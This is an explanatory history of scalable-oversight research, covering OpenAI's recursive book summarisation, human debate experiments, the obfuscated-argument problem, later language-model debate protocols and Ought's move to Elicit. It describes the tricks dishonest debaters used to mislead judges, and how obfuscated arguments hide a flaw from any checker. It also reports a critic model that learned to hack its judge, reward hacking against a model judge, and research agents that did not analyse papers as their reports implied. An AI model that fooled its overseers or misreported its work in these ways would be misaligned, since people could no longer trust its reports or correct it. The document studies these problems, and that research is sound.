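By 2021 OpenAI had GPT-3, whose largest version has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained it to summarise whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Wu had earlier helped Ought with GPT-2, and Christiano was one of the team's two managers. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, while the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

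They did not ask the model how to split a book. A program cut the text into passages, preferably at chapter breaks or blank lines. The model summarised each passage, and then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. An average book produced a tree of about this shape (the number of tasks at the third level follows from the group sizes):

| Level | What the model reads | Tasks per book | Maximum length of summary |
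|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | 200 | 128 tokens |
| First joining | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second joining | Up to 8 summaries | 3 | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | Up to 8 summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. These summaries made each step less isolated than in a strict test of factored cognition. Mosaic's participants had no such running record of the story. One model could do all the tasks because they had the same form.

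### Judging a passage instead of a book

A labeller, one of the people OpenAI paid to write and compare summaries, took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and over an hour to write a summary. A single task in the tree took less than a fiftieth of that time. Wu and colleagues therefore collected their data one task at a time:

1. Run the best available model on the parts of the book below some point in the tree.
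2. Show a labeller the text at that point, which is either a passage of the book or a string of summaries that the model has written.
3. Ask the labeller to write a summary of it, or to choose the better of two that the model has written.
4. Train the model to imitate the written summaries. Use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts what labellers prefer, and then train the summariser to score well on it.

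They estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 of these labels, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books. Splitting a reading question in Mosaic had multiplied the work by at least six, but here splitting the task made each label more than 50 times faster to produce. This was because Mosaic needed people to do most of the tasks in the tree, whereas an OpenAI labeller did one task after the model had done everything beneath it. The saving is per label, and a label for a whole book contains information that a label for a passage lacks. Still, a model's earlier work was helping people to supervise its later work on a real task. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) called the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

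The project's results also support Ought's decision in 2019 to have people judge answers instead of writing them. A smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better on the opening passages of books than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. The comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as written summaries.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which could not have been in GPT-3's original training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, which OpenAI says is about the rating of an average human summary, and over 15 per cent got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

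### Errors from joining summaries

Whole-book summaries also got much lower ratings than the model's work on any single kind of task in the tree. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they rated a faithful summary of a false summary as good work, and an error made at the bottom of the tree could reach the whole-book summary without any labeller catching it.

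In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Missing context had misled judges in the same way in Ought's film-review experiment.

Labellers gave 2 out of 7 to the model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, which contained an error that no single passage would reveal. The novel's narrator, a girl called Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In the summary, the crash kills her best friend, Mo, who later appears at a wedding and sends someone to dance with her mother. The error may have started in passages where Finn is just "I" and the speaker had to be inferred. Labellers reported that confusion between characters was among the most frequent and serious faults, and the researchers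 thought joining summaries together probably made it worse.

Other losses came from compression. The summaries often read as lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues worried most about information scattered through a book, such as small signs of growing love or resentment. Each sign is too minor to include in a summary of its chapter, so none reaches the final summary, although together they may be what the book is about. Mystery novels pose a related problem, because a detail in chapter two may not matter until chapter thirty. Letting the model choose where to divide the text might help with some of this, but the researchers doubted that it would solve everything.

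The ratings give this worry some support. The six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th for the quality of the model's summaries, and non-fiction seems less likely to depend on a plot that runs through every chapter. But six books is a small sample, and the model's training data may have covered their subjects better.

### Climbing the tree did not help

Extra training on passages generally led to better summaries at the next level, as iterated amplification requires. But a model trained only to summarize the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, separately and then together, did about as well on whole books as models trained on all levels. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

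Wu and colleagues could not explain this. Labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they were shown were less coherent, so the training signal may have been poorer near the top. The researchers had also barely tuned their largest models, because of the cost, and could not rule out a bug. The result is disappointing for the method, but it could reflect either a limit of decomposition or an ordinary engineering failure.

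They had also considered letting labellers go back to the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, which might have caught errors like the ones about Finn and Mo. They decided against it for the time being, partly because the models could take in so little text. This limit was one reason they skipped distillation, which would have meant training a model to summarize a book directly. They expected distillation to save little computation, since most of it went into summarizing the passages. Of the steps in iterated amplification, they therefore tested only amplification, taking the way the book was split as given and having people supervise a model that had the help of its own earlier answers.

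One side experiment helps show how much the fixed cuts hurt the summaries. The researchers took 100 questions about books and film scripts and gave the model each question at every step of its tree, so that it could pick out what was relevant in each passage. By their own count, the final summaries answered 29 of the questions correctly, against 10 for ordinary summaries. The same procedure cut the text in both cases, so the model must have dropped some of the information in the ordinary trees because nothing at the lower levels indicated what the top would need. Fixing this with a supplied split meant rerunning the entire tree, about 224 summaries for an average book, for every new question.

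## Human debates at OpenAI and the problem of obfuscated arguments

In OpenAI's book summarization trees, an error at a low level could reach the final summary because nobody had a reason to look for it. Debate provides that reason by having two experts defend different answers before a judge who knows less than either, so that each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. OpenAI tested debate with human debaters from 2019 and changed the rules each time a dishonest debater found a way to win. In 2020 the researchers ran into obfuscated arguments, a problem that no rule change fixed and that they believed also limited iterated amplification.

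### One path through a large argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents against each other in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one, so that training agents to win would also train them to be honest.

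Debate resembles Ought's factored evaluation in that experts who know the subject guide a person with little context to the flawed step in an argument. Ought's full game gave every subquestion its own judge, whereas a debate follows a single path down the tree, and the judgment of the last step settles the whole question. If an argument splits in two at each of 20 levels, a debate reaches one of the 1,048,576 steps at the bottom after 20 choices. Beth Barnes, who worked on the experiments, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification.

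In *Writeup*, their 2020 account of the experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrated the descent with prime numbers:

1. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater objects that there are eight.
2. The dishonest debater supports the total by claiming that five of them are no larger than 10. The honest debater objects that there are four.
3. The dishonest debater supports the five by claiming that two primes lie between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one, which is 7.

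The judge has to decide only the last dispute, and can do so without counting the primes up to 20.

Irving and colleagues described the gain using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by reading one written proof, and any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a debate with perfect play. PSPACE includes working out who wins many long board games. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest debater always knows which branch contains the error.

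### Physics questions for people who don't know physics

The OpenAI team first had debaters exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters. It planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only one explanation. The workers rushed. The team then switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

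Barnes and colleagues then stopped looking for a statistical advantage over a baseline and set a new target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, and dishonest answers should strike both participants and experimenters as fundamentally disadvantaged. This was much stricter than Ought's standard for its film-review trees. The team did not claim to have met the target, and neither of the two OpenAI write-ups reports how often judges were right, so outsiders cannot tell how close the team came.

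The team tried debates about texts that the judge could see only through quotes, as Ought did, before settling on problems from the book *Thinking Physics* because these use concepts unfamiliar to the judge. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice already displaces its own weight in water. The team rejected a question about the behaviour of slinkies because videos showed what happens but no debater could explain why.

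The team later screened its paid judges. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they were attentive but still needed the debaters' help. The debaters were contractors and members of the team, and Barnes sometimes played both sides.

### A rule for every trick

Dishonest debaters found several ways to escape. The team answered each with a rule:

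| What the dishonest debater did | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Both sides list their claims, and the next round concerns one objection to one claim |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Each round also asks which answer the claims favour, and the debate can turn to that question |
| Changed the meaning of a word between rounds | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
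| Asked the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next branch costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Won by overstating probabilities | Debaters score points for the accuracy of their probabilities |

Ambiguous wording can make it hard to isolate a step in an argument. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. An honest opponent had 250 characters to explain this to someone new to the idea of displacement.

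In cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step would later be attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. Either the answer makes one step false or the copies contradict one another, which the honest debater can quote. People can't be copied, so the team used stand-ins, such as a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original claim.

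Probabilities needed a different repair. Suppose a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the better forecast wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team instead rewarded each debater by the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be the case. The honest debater's average lead is then

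$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086.$$

The dishonest debater gains a little whenever the claim is true and loses heavily when it is false.

### An error that nobody can find

While playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes found a trick that none of these rules prevented. She believed that without friction both streams had to go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest debater could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure falls where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one stream goes farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

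In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

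The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But if they could reliably identify which one, they could keep narrowing the range until they found the factors, which is beyond any known method.

The dishonest debater can also use the honest debater's reply against the honest argument, which is that a certain lemma is true and makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater answers that one of these steps must be wrong, though it is unclear which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this case to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking the test is much easier than finding the factors. They thought their physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

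They also gave a general recipe in formal logic. Let F be a false statement that the dishonest debater wants to defend. The debater picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and "A implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and nobody knows which. To support A, the debater picks another even-chance statement B and claims

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

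If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. Splitting "A implies F" the same way with a third statement, C, gives four claims. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round of splitting doubles the number of claims and halves the chance that any particular claim is false.

### Why checking the weakest step fails

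An obfuscated argument that splits each claim in two has 1,024 steps after ten levels, with one error among them. An honest expert who knows the conclusion is false, but can't find the error, would still rate each step about 99.9 per cent likely to be true. Ought's film-review experiment accepted a claim if its weakest step cleared a threshold, and the best-fitting threshold was 23 per cent. That rule would accept the false conclusion here at almost any threshold, because even the weakest step is rated 99.9 per cent likely.

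Multiplying the probabilities does not help enough. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.37,$$

but the real chance is zero, because the recipe guarantees one false step. A debate that goes down a random path finds it once in 1,024 attempts. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, someone would have to check 973 of the steps.

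Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge can't distrust an argument just for its length. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments. With less than half of each argument tree filled in, each had roughly 20 to 30 claims, and in many of the last steps the judge would have had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. Ought's judges disagreed widely about a few lines of film criticism, so ordinary readers seem unlikely to be able to tell 99 per cent confidence from 96.

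An expert may still sense that an argument is suspicious. In the comments under the post, Barnes gave the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach to a problem will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but it comes from experience, and no short chain of steps would convey it to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. For the first kind, a debater could write out the whole argument for a trained checker to go through, without a debate. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

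### What it means for HCH

An unlimited HCH tree could test every possible factor of RSA-2048 and would find the false claim, so the problem does not show that such a tree would go wrong. Iterated amplification replaces the tree below each subquestion with a trained model that has limited computing power. If asked whether the number has a factor below X, the model can only guess. In reply to a reader, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. She said that nobody can always tell such a tree from a good one "without unpacking the entire tree", a step that distillation was supposed to make unnecessary.

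Obfuscated arguments are the most specific technical reason in the record for doubting the method, and the problem concerns scale more than splitting itself. The evidence is narrow, though. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they studied few questions. Barnes also told a commenter that they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws.

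This finding led Barnes and Christiano to ask when people can trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer by debate. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better suited to this question than experiments with people. A later commenter asked whether the problem of obfuscated arguments was the main cause of the apparent decline of interest in iterated amplification.

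### Written debates for human readers

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler kind of debate. Freelance writers wrote rebuttals to existing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a short story. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the story. They chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time when they saw only the story and quoted passages, 72.8 per cent when they also saw an argument for each answer, and 72.2 per cent when they saw rebuttals as well.

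The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, the arguments still did not help. An earlier study with a single argument on each side had also found no benefit.

The researchers rated arguments for correct answers higher on average than arguments for wrong ones, so good arguments for the truth were available. But the judges could not ask questions, and no rule made the writers narrow their dispute to one sentence. The judges could also read much of the evidence themselves. The study is therefore evidence against simply showing people two opposing essays, but it provides little evidence about the structured debates at OpenAI or about obfuscation.

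### Debates between models

Results with language models as debaters have been better. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time while a weaker judge questions the model. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies with human and model judges in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

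Those comparisons do not show that training models to debate makes judges more accurate. A 2023 attempt found no significant gain from such training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of code, logic and mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

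*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment with a weak judge. One model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a much smaller model judged. The proposer's accuracy rose more than with consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after first agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The plotted results came from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy.

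Other training experiments suggest that debate can help against this kind of exploitation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, a model trained alone on a model judge's verdicts kept earning higher scores while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate could reduce this problem. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found that extra rounds helped where debaters had begun to exploit the judge, but that optimising both debaters worked about as well as optimising the proposer against a fixed critic.

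These results are encouraging for debate as a source of training rewards, but most of the tasks have answers that a program or an answer key can check. The experiments test whether a critic helps a weak judge, and were not designed to include long arguments whose flaw neither model can find.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addressed that problem directly. Their protocol no longer requires the honest critic to find the false step. A prover, Alice, argues for an answer, and an estimator, Bob, states how likely each part of her argument is to be true:

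1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim, and at the bottom a human judges the last claim.

Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she correctly predicts its direction, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. In each round she can also earn points by showing that Bob's probability for a claim doesn't match what his probabilities for its parts imply.

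Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such split it is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

But Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. If the conclusion needs every one of them, his small doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, and an honest Alice can expose only a small error in each. The protocol therefore works for her only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped,

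$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q.

The theorem shows that Alice can secure a positive expected reward against any Bob if she has a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim. It also shows that if she argues dishonestly, even with an unstable and obfuscated argument, some Bob with only moderately more computation than she has can keep her average reward low. On most questions, Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee this for every question.

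How much "moderately" means depends on q, the number of subclaims. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³𐞥, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter, and it leaves open whether training would find him. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected in the 2026 revision.

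Those three and Brown-Cohen then proposed a simpler game. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice also states which subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, or he can choose one to dispute. Suppose Alice falsely argues that most papers in a field support her. If she claims that two thirds do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of those, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she claims that 50 out of 99 do, he might have to check all 50 to find an error, but the rules don't allow such a delicate argument.

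Over d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 papers at each of three levels, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but ρᵈ is only 64. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgment is through verdicts. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each player whatever the other does.

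For the ten-level logical argument, where each claim needs both of its parts, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 1,024, the number of steps, so the new protocols save nothing. They formalize the limit that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and show how much a judge can gain when the evidence is redundant. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested requiring computer-checkable proofs and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

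Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made what they describe as the first attempt to train models in the prover-estimator game, using reading-comprehension questions. The models did not become more truthful. They settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. But they used two copies of a model with only a billion parameters, trained them for at most 100 iterations, and based the estimator's training on a stronger model's verdicts instead of the game's rewards. Their result shows that the theorem does not provide a working training method, but larger models might still be able to learn the game.

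## Why the organisations turned to other work

Both organisations had stopped testing decomposition with people long before these protocols for machine debaters appeared. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and the OpenAI debate team published its findings on obfuscated arguments a year later. The OpenAI researchers explained why they wanted to change methods. Ought does not seem to have published a reason, so it has to be inferred from Ought's announcements, its donors' grant records, and interviews its founders gave years later.

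### Between October 2019 and February 2020

In October 2019 Ought still expected to continue its factored cognition experiments, but they ended two or three months later. It had planned months of work on strategies, was rebuilding Mosaic, and had recruited a review board of ten academics, including professors at Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley. Ought also believed it had met its main goal for the first half of 2019, which was to get its experiments to the point where they could produce substantial evidence about factored cognition.

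Ought mentioned this only in passing in 2020, when it introduced its next project. The film-review report of January 2020 contained no hint of it and still presented its analysis as a framework for future experiments. In February, Ought described its current work as small in scale and "mostly with human experts". Perhaps the staff had ended one series of experiments but had not yet decided to stop using human participants, or perhaps the description was out of date.

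In about 2023, Wei Dai asked about the missing experiments in a comment under Evans's announcement. It was still the only comment there in September 2025. Part of the answer is in Ought's *Updates*. After the film-review report, Ought published a fundraising announcement, a post on forecasting and a series on a product called Elicit, but announced no further experiments of the same kind there.

### Money and staff

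Ought did not turn to other work for lack of money. It announced $3.8 million in new donations in February 2020 (Ought 2020). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave about $2.6 million, including $260,000 from a partnership with Ben Delo and Effective Giving. Christiano gave $900,000, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $150,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $100,000, and smaller donors gave the rest.

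At the October 2019 rate of $3,750 a week, the new donations would have paid Ought's participants for 19 years, excluding staff and software costs. Larger trees would have required more money, but mainly more time. If each judgment took five minutes (a guess), 100 film-review trees of depth 5, with about 1,170 judgments each, would have taken 9,750 hours and about $244,000, which Ought could have afforded. But at 150 hours a week, the participants would have needed 65 weeks, and Ought might then have had to change the instructions and start again.

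The donors also left Ought free to move away from experiments with people, because both of their grants were for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes a first grant of $525,000 in May 2018. Together with money from Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, it was meant to pay for up to three new staff and last one to three years. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* records another $1,333,333 in January 2020, just after the experiments had ended, and still describes Ought as doing research on factored cognition.

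Open Philanthropy may have been less interested in Ought's later work. By July 2022 it had given Ought a little over $3.1 million, the sum of the 2018 grant and the donations announced in February 2020. The largest later sum, $5 million, came from the Future Fund, which the founders of the crypto exchange FTX financed. But Ought may not have needed more from Open Philanthropy, which gave no public verdict on the experiments.

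Ought struggled to hire. Jungwon Byun joined as chief operating officer in June 2019 to run finance, recruiting and the logistics of the experiments, but in October Ought was still looking for an engineering lead and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. The vacancy may have delayed the new version of Mosaic, but it can't explain why Ought moved from experiments to a software product, because a product needs more engineers than experiments do. Ought was still short of engineers in 2022.

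### A forecasting tool, then a research assistant

Ought built Elicit in 2020 as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which means predicting events when there is too little data to fit a statistical model. Users typed in their beliefs about a question, and Elicit turned them into a probability distribution and showed what else they implied. For example, if a user gave a project a 30 per cent chance of finishing before June and an 80 per cent chance of finishing before September, Elicit would show a 50 per cent chance of finishing between June and August. A user who thought this was too high could adjust the numbers. Users could also break a question into parts and attach notes to each.

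Ought's work on forecasting was related to its earlier research. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explained that many decisions depend on a pair of forecasts. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising, for example, needs to predict its revenue with and without the advertisements. Such questions offer few examples to learn from and slow feedback, and the argument for iterated amplification had started from the same two obstacles. Ought thought that imitation alone would probably not take a system far beyond human ability, and that reinforcement learning needed quicker feedback. To go further, developers would probably have to add "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate".

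"Unproven" is a fair summary of what Ought had learned by then. It still expected to need these methods, and it called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thinking to machines. It also wrote that "human work is too expensive" to make good reasoning abundant. Ought used this to argue for automating the product and did not give it as a reason for ending the experiments, though it would apply to them too.

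Elicit also offered a way to avoid paying contractors to demonstrate how to split questions, because people making their own forecasts would provide the demonstrations for free. Ought hoped that Elicit would learn by imitating the reasoning steps that users shared in the tool, until it could suggest whole decompositions for them to accept or reject. This saving is a good reason for a research group to want a product, though Ought did not present it as its motive.

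Ought soon changed direction again, inviting testers in December 2020 to try a research assistant based on GPT-3. Over the following year, Elicit became a tool for finding and summarising academic papers. Ought said it made the change because it had found that, for many questions, the hard part was the research and reasoning behind a forecast, and better forecasting software did not help much with that.

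### Results, waiting, or a better opportunity

In August 2022 Ought's staff spent a day answering questions from the public. They explained why they were building a product, and someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, but they did not say why the human experiments had ended. Stuhlmüller and Byun came closer to an explanation in an April 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Byun described the participants as stand-ins for AI systems that did not yet exist. Stuhlmüller said that if Ought had had such systems in 2017, it could have run the same experiments with them instead of people.

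This suggests that Ought postponed the work until models improved. In October 2019 it said it was working with people because models were too weak, and it later returned to factored cognition with language models. But GPT-3 appeared in the middle of 2020, about half a year after the experiments ended, and the first version of Elicit left most of the thinking to its users. Better models can explain what Ought did from December 2020 onwards, but they can explain why it stopped the experiments only if it expected models to improve. Stuhlmüller may have expected this. Byun recalled telling him that he was wasting his time on GPT-2, which she thought clearly couldn't do anything, and she later decided that he had been right.

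The interview more directly supports the explanation that Ought changed its work because it saw a better opportunity. Byun said that she and Stuhlmüller were "product people at heart". Building a product seemed to them a more direct way to affect people's lives than publishing research that somebody else would have to turn into one. Stuhlmüller had considered a startup before founding Ought but concluded that it was too early, and Byun had wanted to found a company for years. Ought already called itself a hybrid of research and product in February 2020, before it had a product. Byun dated the decision to build one to the start of 2021. She must have meant the research assistant, since the forecasting tool was already public in 2020.

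Nobody at Ought has said that disappointing results ended the experiments, but the timing makes it plausible that they played a part. The film-review results were brittle, and improving the method meant starting again with simpler material. The team had hoped for conclusive evidence within a year and might well have decided that another year of experiments was a poor use of its time. It need not have lost confidence in the idea, which Ought went on using.

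Byun, who posts on LessWrong as jungofthewon, thought people could endlessly trade real-world examples for and against splitting up work, and found this uninteresting. She wanted to know how researchers in the field could learn properly from results, and suggested borrowing practices such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Preregistration would have avoided the main doubt about the settings in Ought's own film-review analysis.

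Ought turned to other work because its founders wanted to build something useful, the experiments were going slowly, and capable models soon made a product possible. The interviews probably overstate how orderly this change was, because Stuhlmüller and Byun were by then running a company and the early research made a good origin story for it.

### Supervising the process

Ought kept part of the idea under another name. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), it placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, developers reward good final results without specifying how the model should reach them. In a process-based system, the answer comes from a series of steps that people understand and endorse.

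Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Developers could train one model to read forty papers and write a verdict, rewarding verdicts that readers like. Or they could build a system in which separate steps find the trials, read off the number of patients in each, extract the change in blood pressure, and combine the figures. A doctor who doubts the second system's verdict can open the step that counted the patients and compare the number with the paper. With the first system, the doctor can only ask the model to explain itself, and the explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached the verdict.

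Ought argued that supervising a system's reasoning process, rather than its outcomes, is better now for open-ended questions, which have no outcome to measure. It also argued that this would be safer later, when a system trained only on people's ratings might learn to game them. If developers build the system from small parts whose jobs they understand, less of its behaviour depends on what one large model has learned. Stuhlmüller did not expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, but he thought that reducing it would help.

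The steps in such a system don't share the wider context, just like the workers in Mosaic. In 2018 Ought isolated workers to test whether small contributions could add up to a solution. Now it isolated steps so that the written reasoning would be what actually produced the answer, since a step that sees only its own inputs can't draw on considerations that nobody wrote down. The new approach also dropped several parts of iterated amplification:

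- There is no distillation, because a process-based system keeps the steps so that people can inspect them.
- In the early Elicit, the developers worked out which steps an expert would take and trained models to do each one. This is a supplied decomposition.
- The immediate aim was to bring models up to the level of novice researchers and then of experts, and not yet to surpass them.

During the 2022 question session, one person objected that the small models might themselves have the wrong aims, and that a very effective combination of them could still do something nobody wanted. Ought replied that a small model with a narrow job, such as deciding whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, has little room to hide knowledge from its supervisors. This is a good answer for the individual models but a weaker one for the whole system, because checking each paragraph for a placebo doesn't show whether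 the system addressed the right questions about the study.

Longer context windows let models read more text at once, which weakened one practical reason for splitting tasks. Elicit originally had to cut a paper into chunks and find the one that held the answer, which also told the user where the answer came from. Byun said that once a model could read the whole paper, the team's focus shifted from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation. Ought had made the same shift with human participants in 2019. Elicit sometimes had a second model estimate how confident a user should be in the first one's answer, and flagged doubtful answers for the user to check.

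### Elicit leaves Ought

In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, by then a separate public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose). Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit too. An independent board of Christiano, Evans and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, with an outside valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

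Elicit raised $9 million and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month, up from about 10,000 in August 2022. By 2026 it was working with seven of the 20 largest life-sciences companies, according to *Radically Better Reasoning*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with both founders. Its customers included biologists ranking possible drug targets and commercial teams that had to justify a drug's price to insurers and regulators.

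In that interview Stuhlmüller said he had told several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. They replied that they had not done what he asked. He blamed training that rewards the finished report. The test was informal, he gave no figures, and he sells an alternative, but a reader who looked only at the reports would not have noticed the problem.

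Elicit's remedy is a small programming language. A model writes a program that calls other models to screen each paper and extract its data. Ordinary software then runs the program as written, so every paper gets the same treatment, even across thousands of papers. Elicit's developers used to choose the steps, but now the model does. This is closer to the model-chosen decomposition that GPT-2 could not manage in 2019, and people can still inspect each step. Stuhlmüller still considered it an open question how much people should check the process and how much they should instead get better at checking the results.

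### Christiano and OpenAI

At OpenAI, the experimental finding of obfuscated arguments led Barnes and Christiano to look to theory and machine-learning experiments instead of more debates between people. They were not simply waiting for better models.

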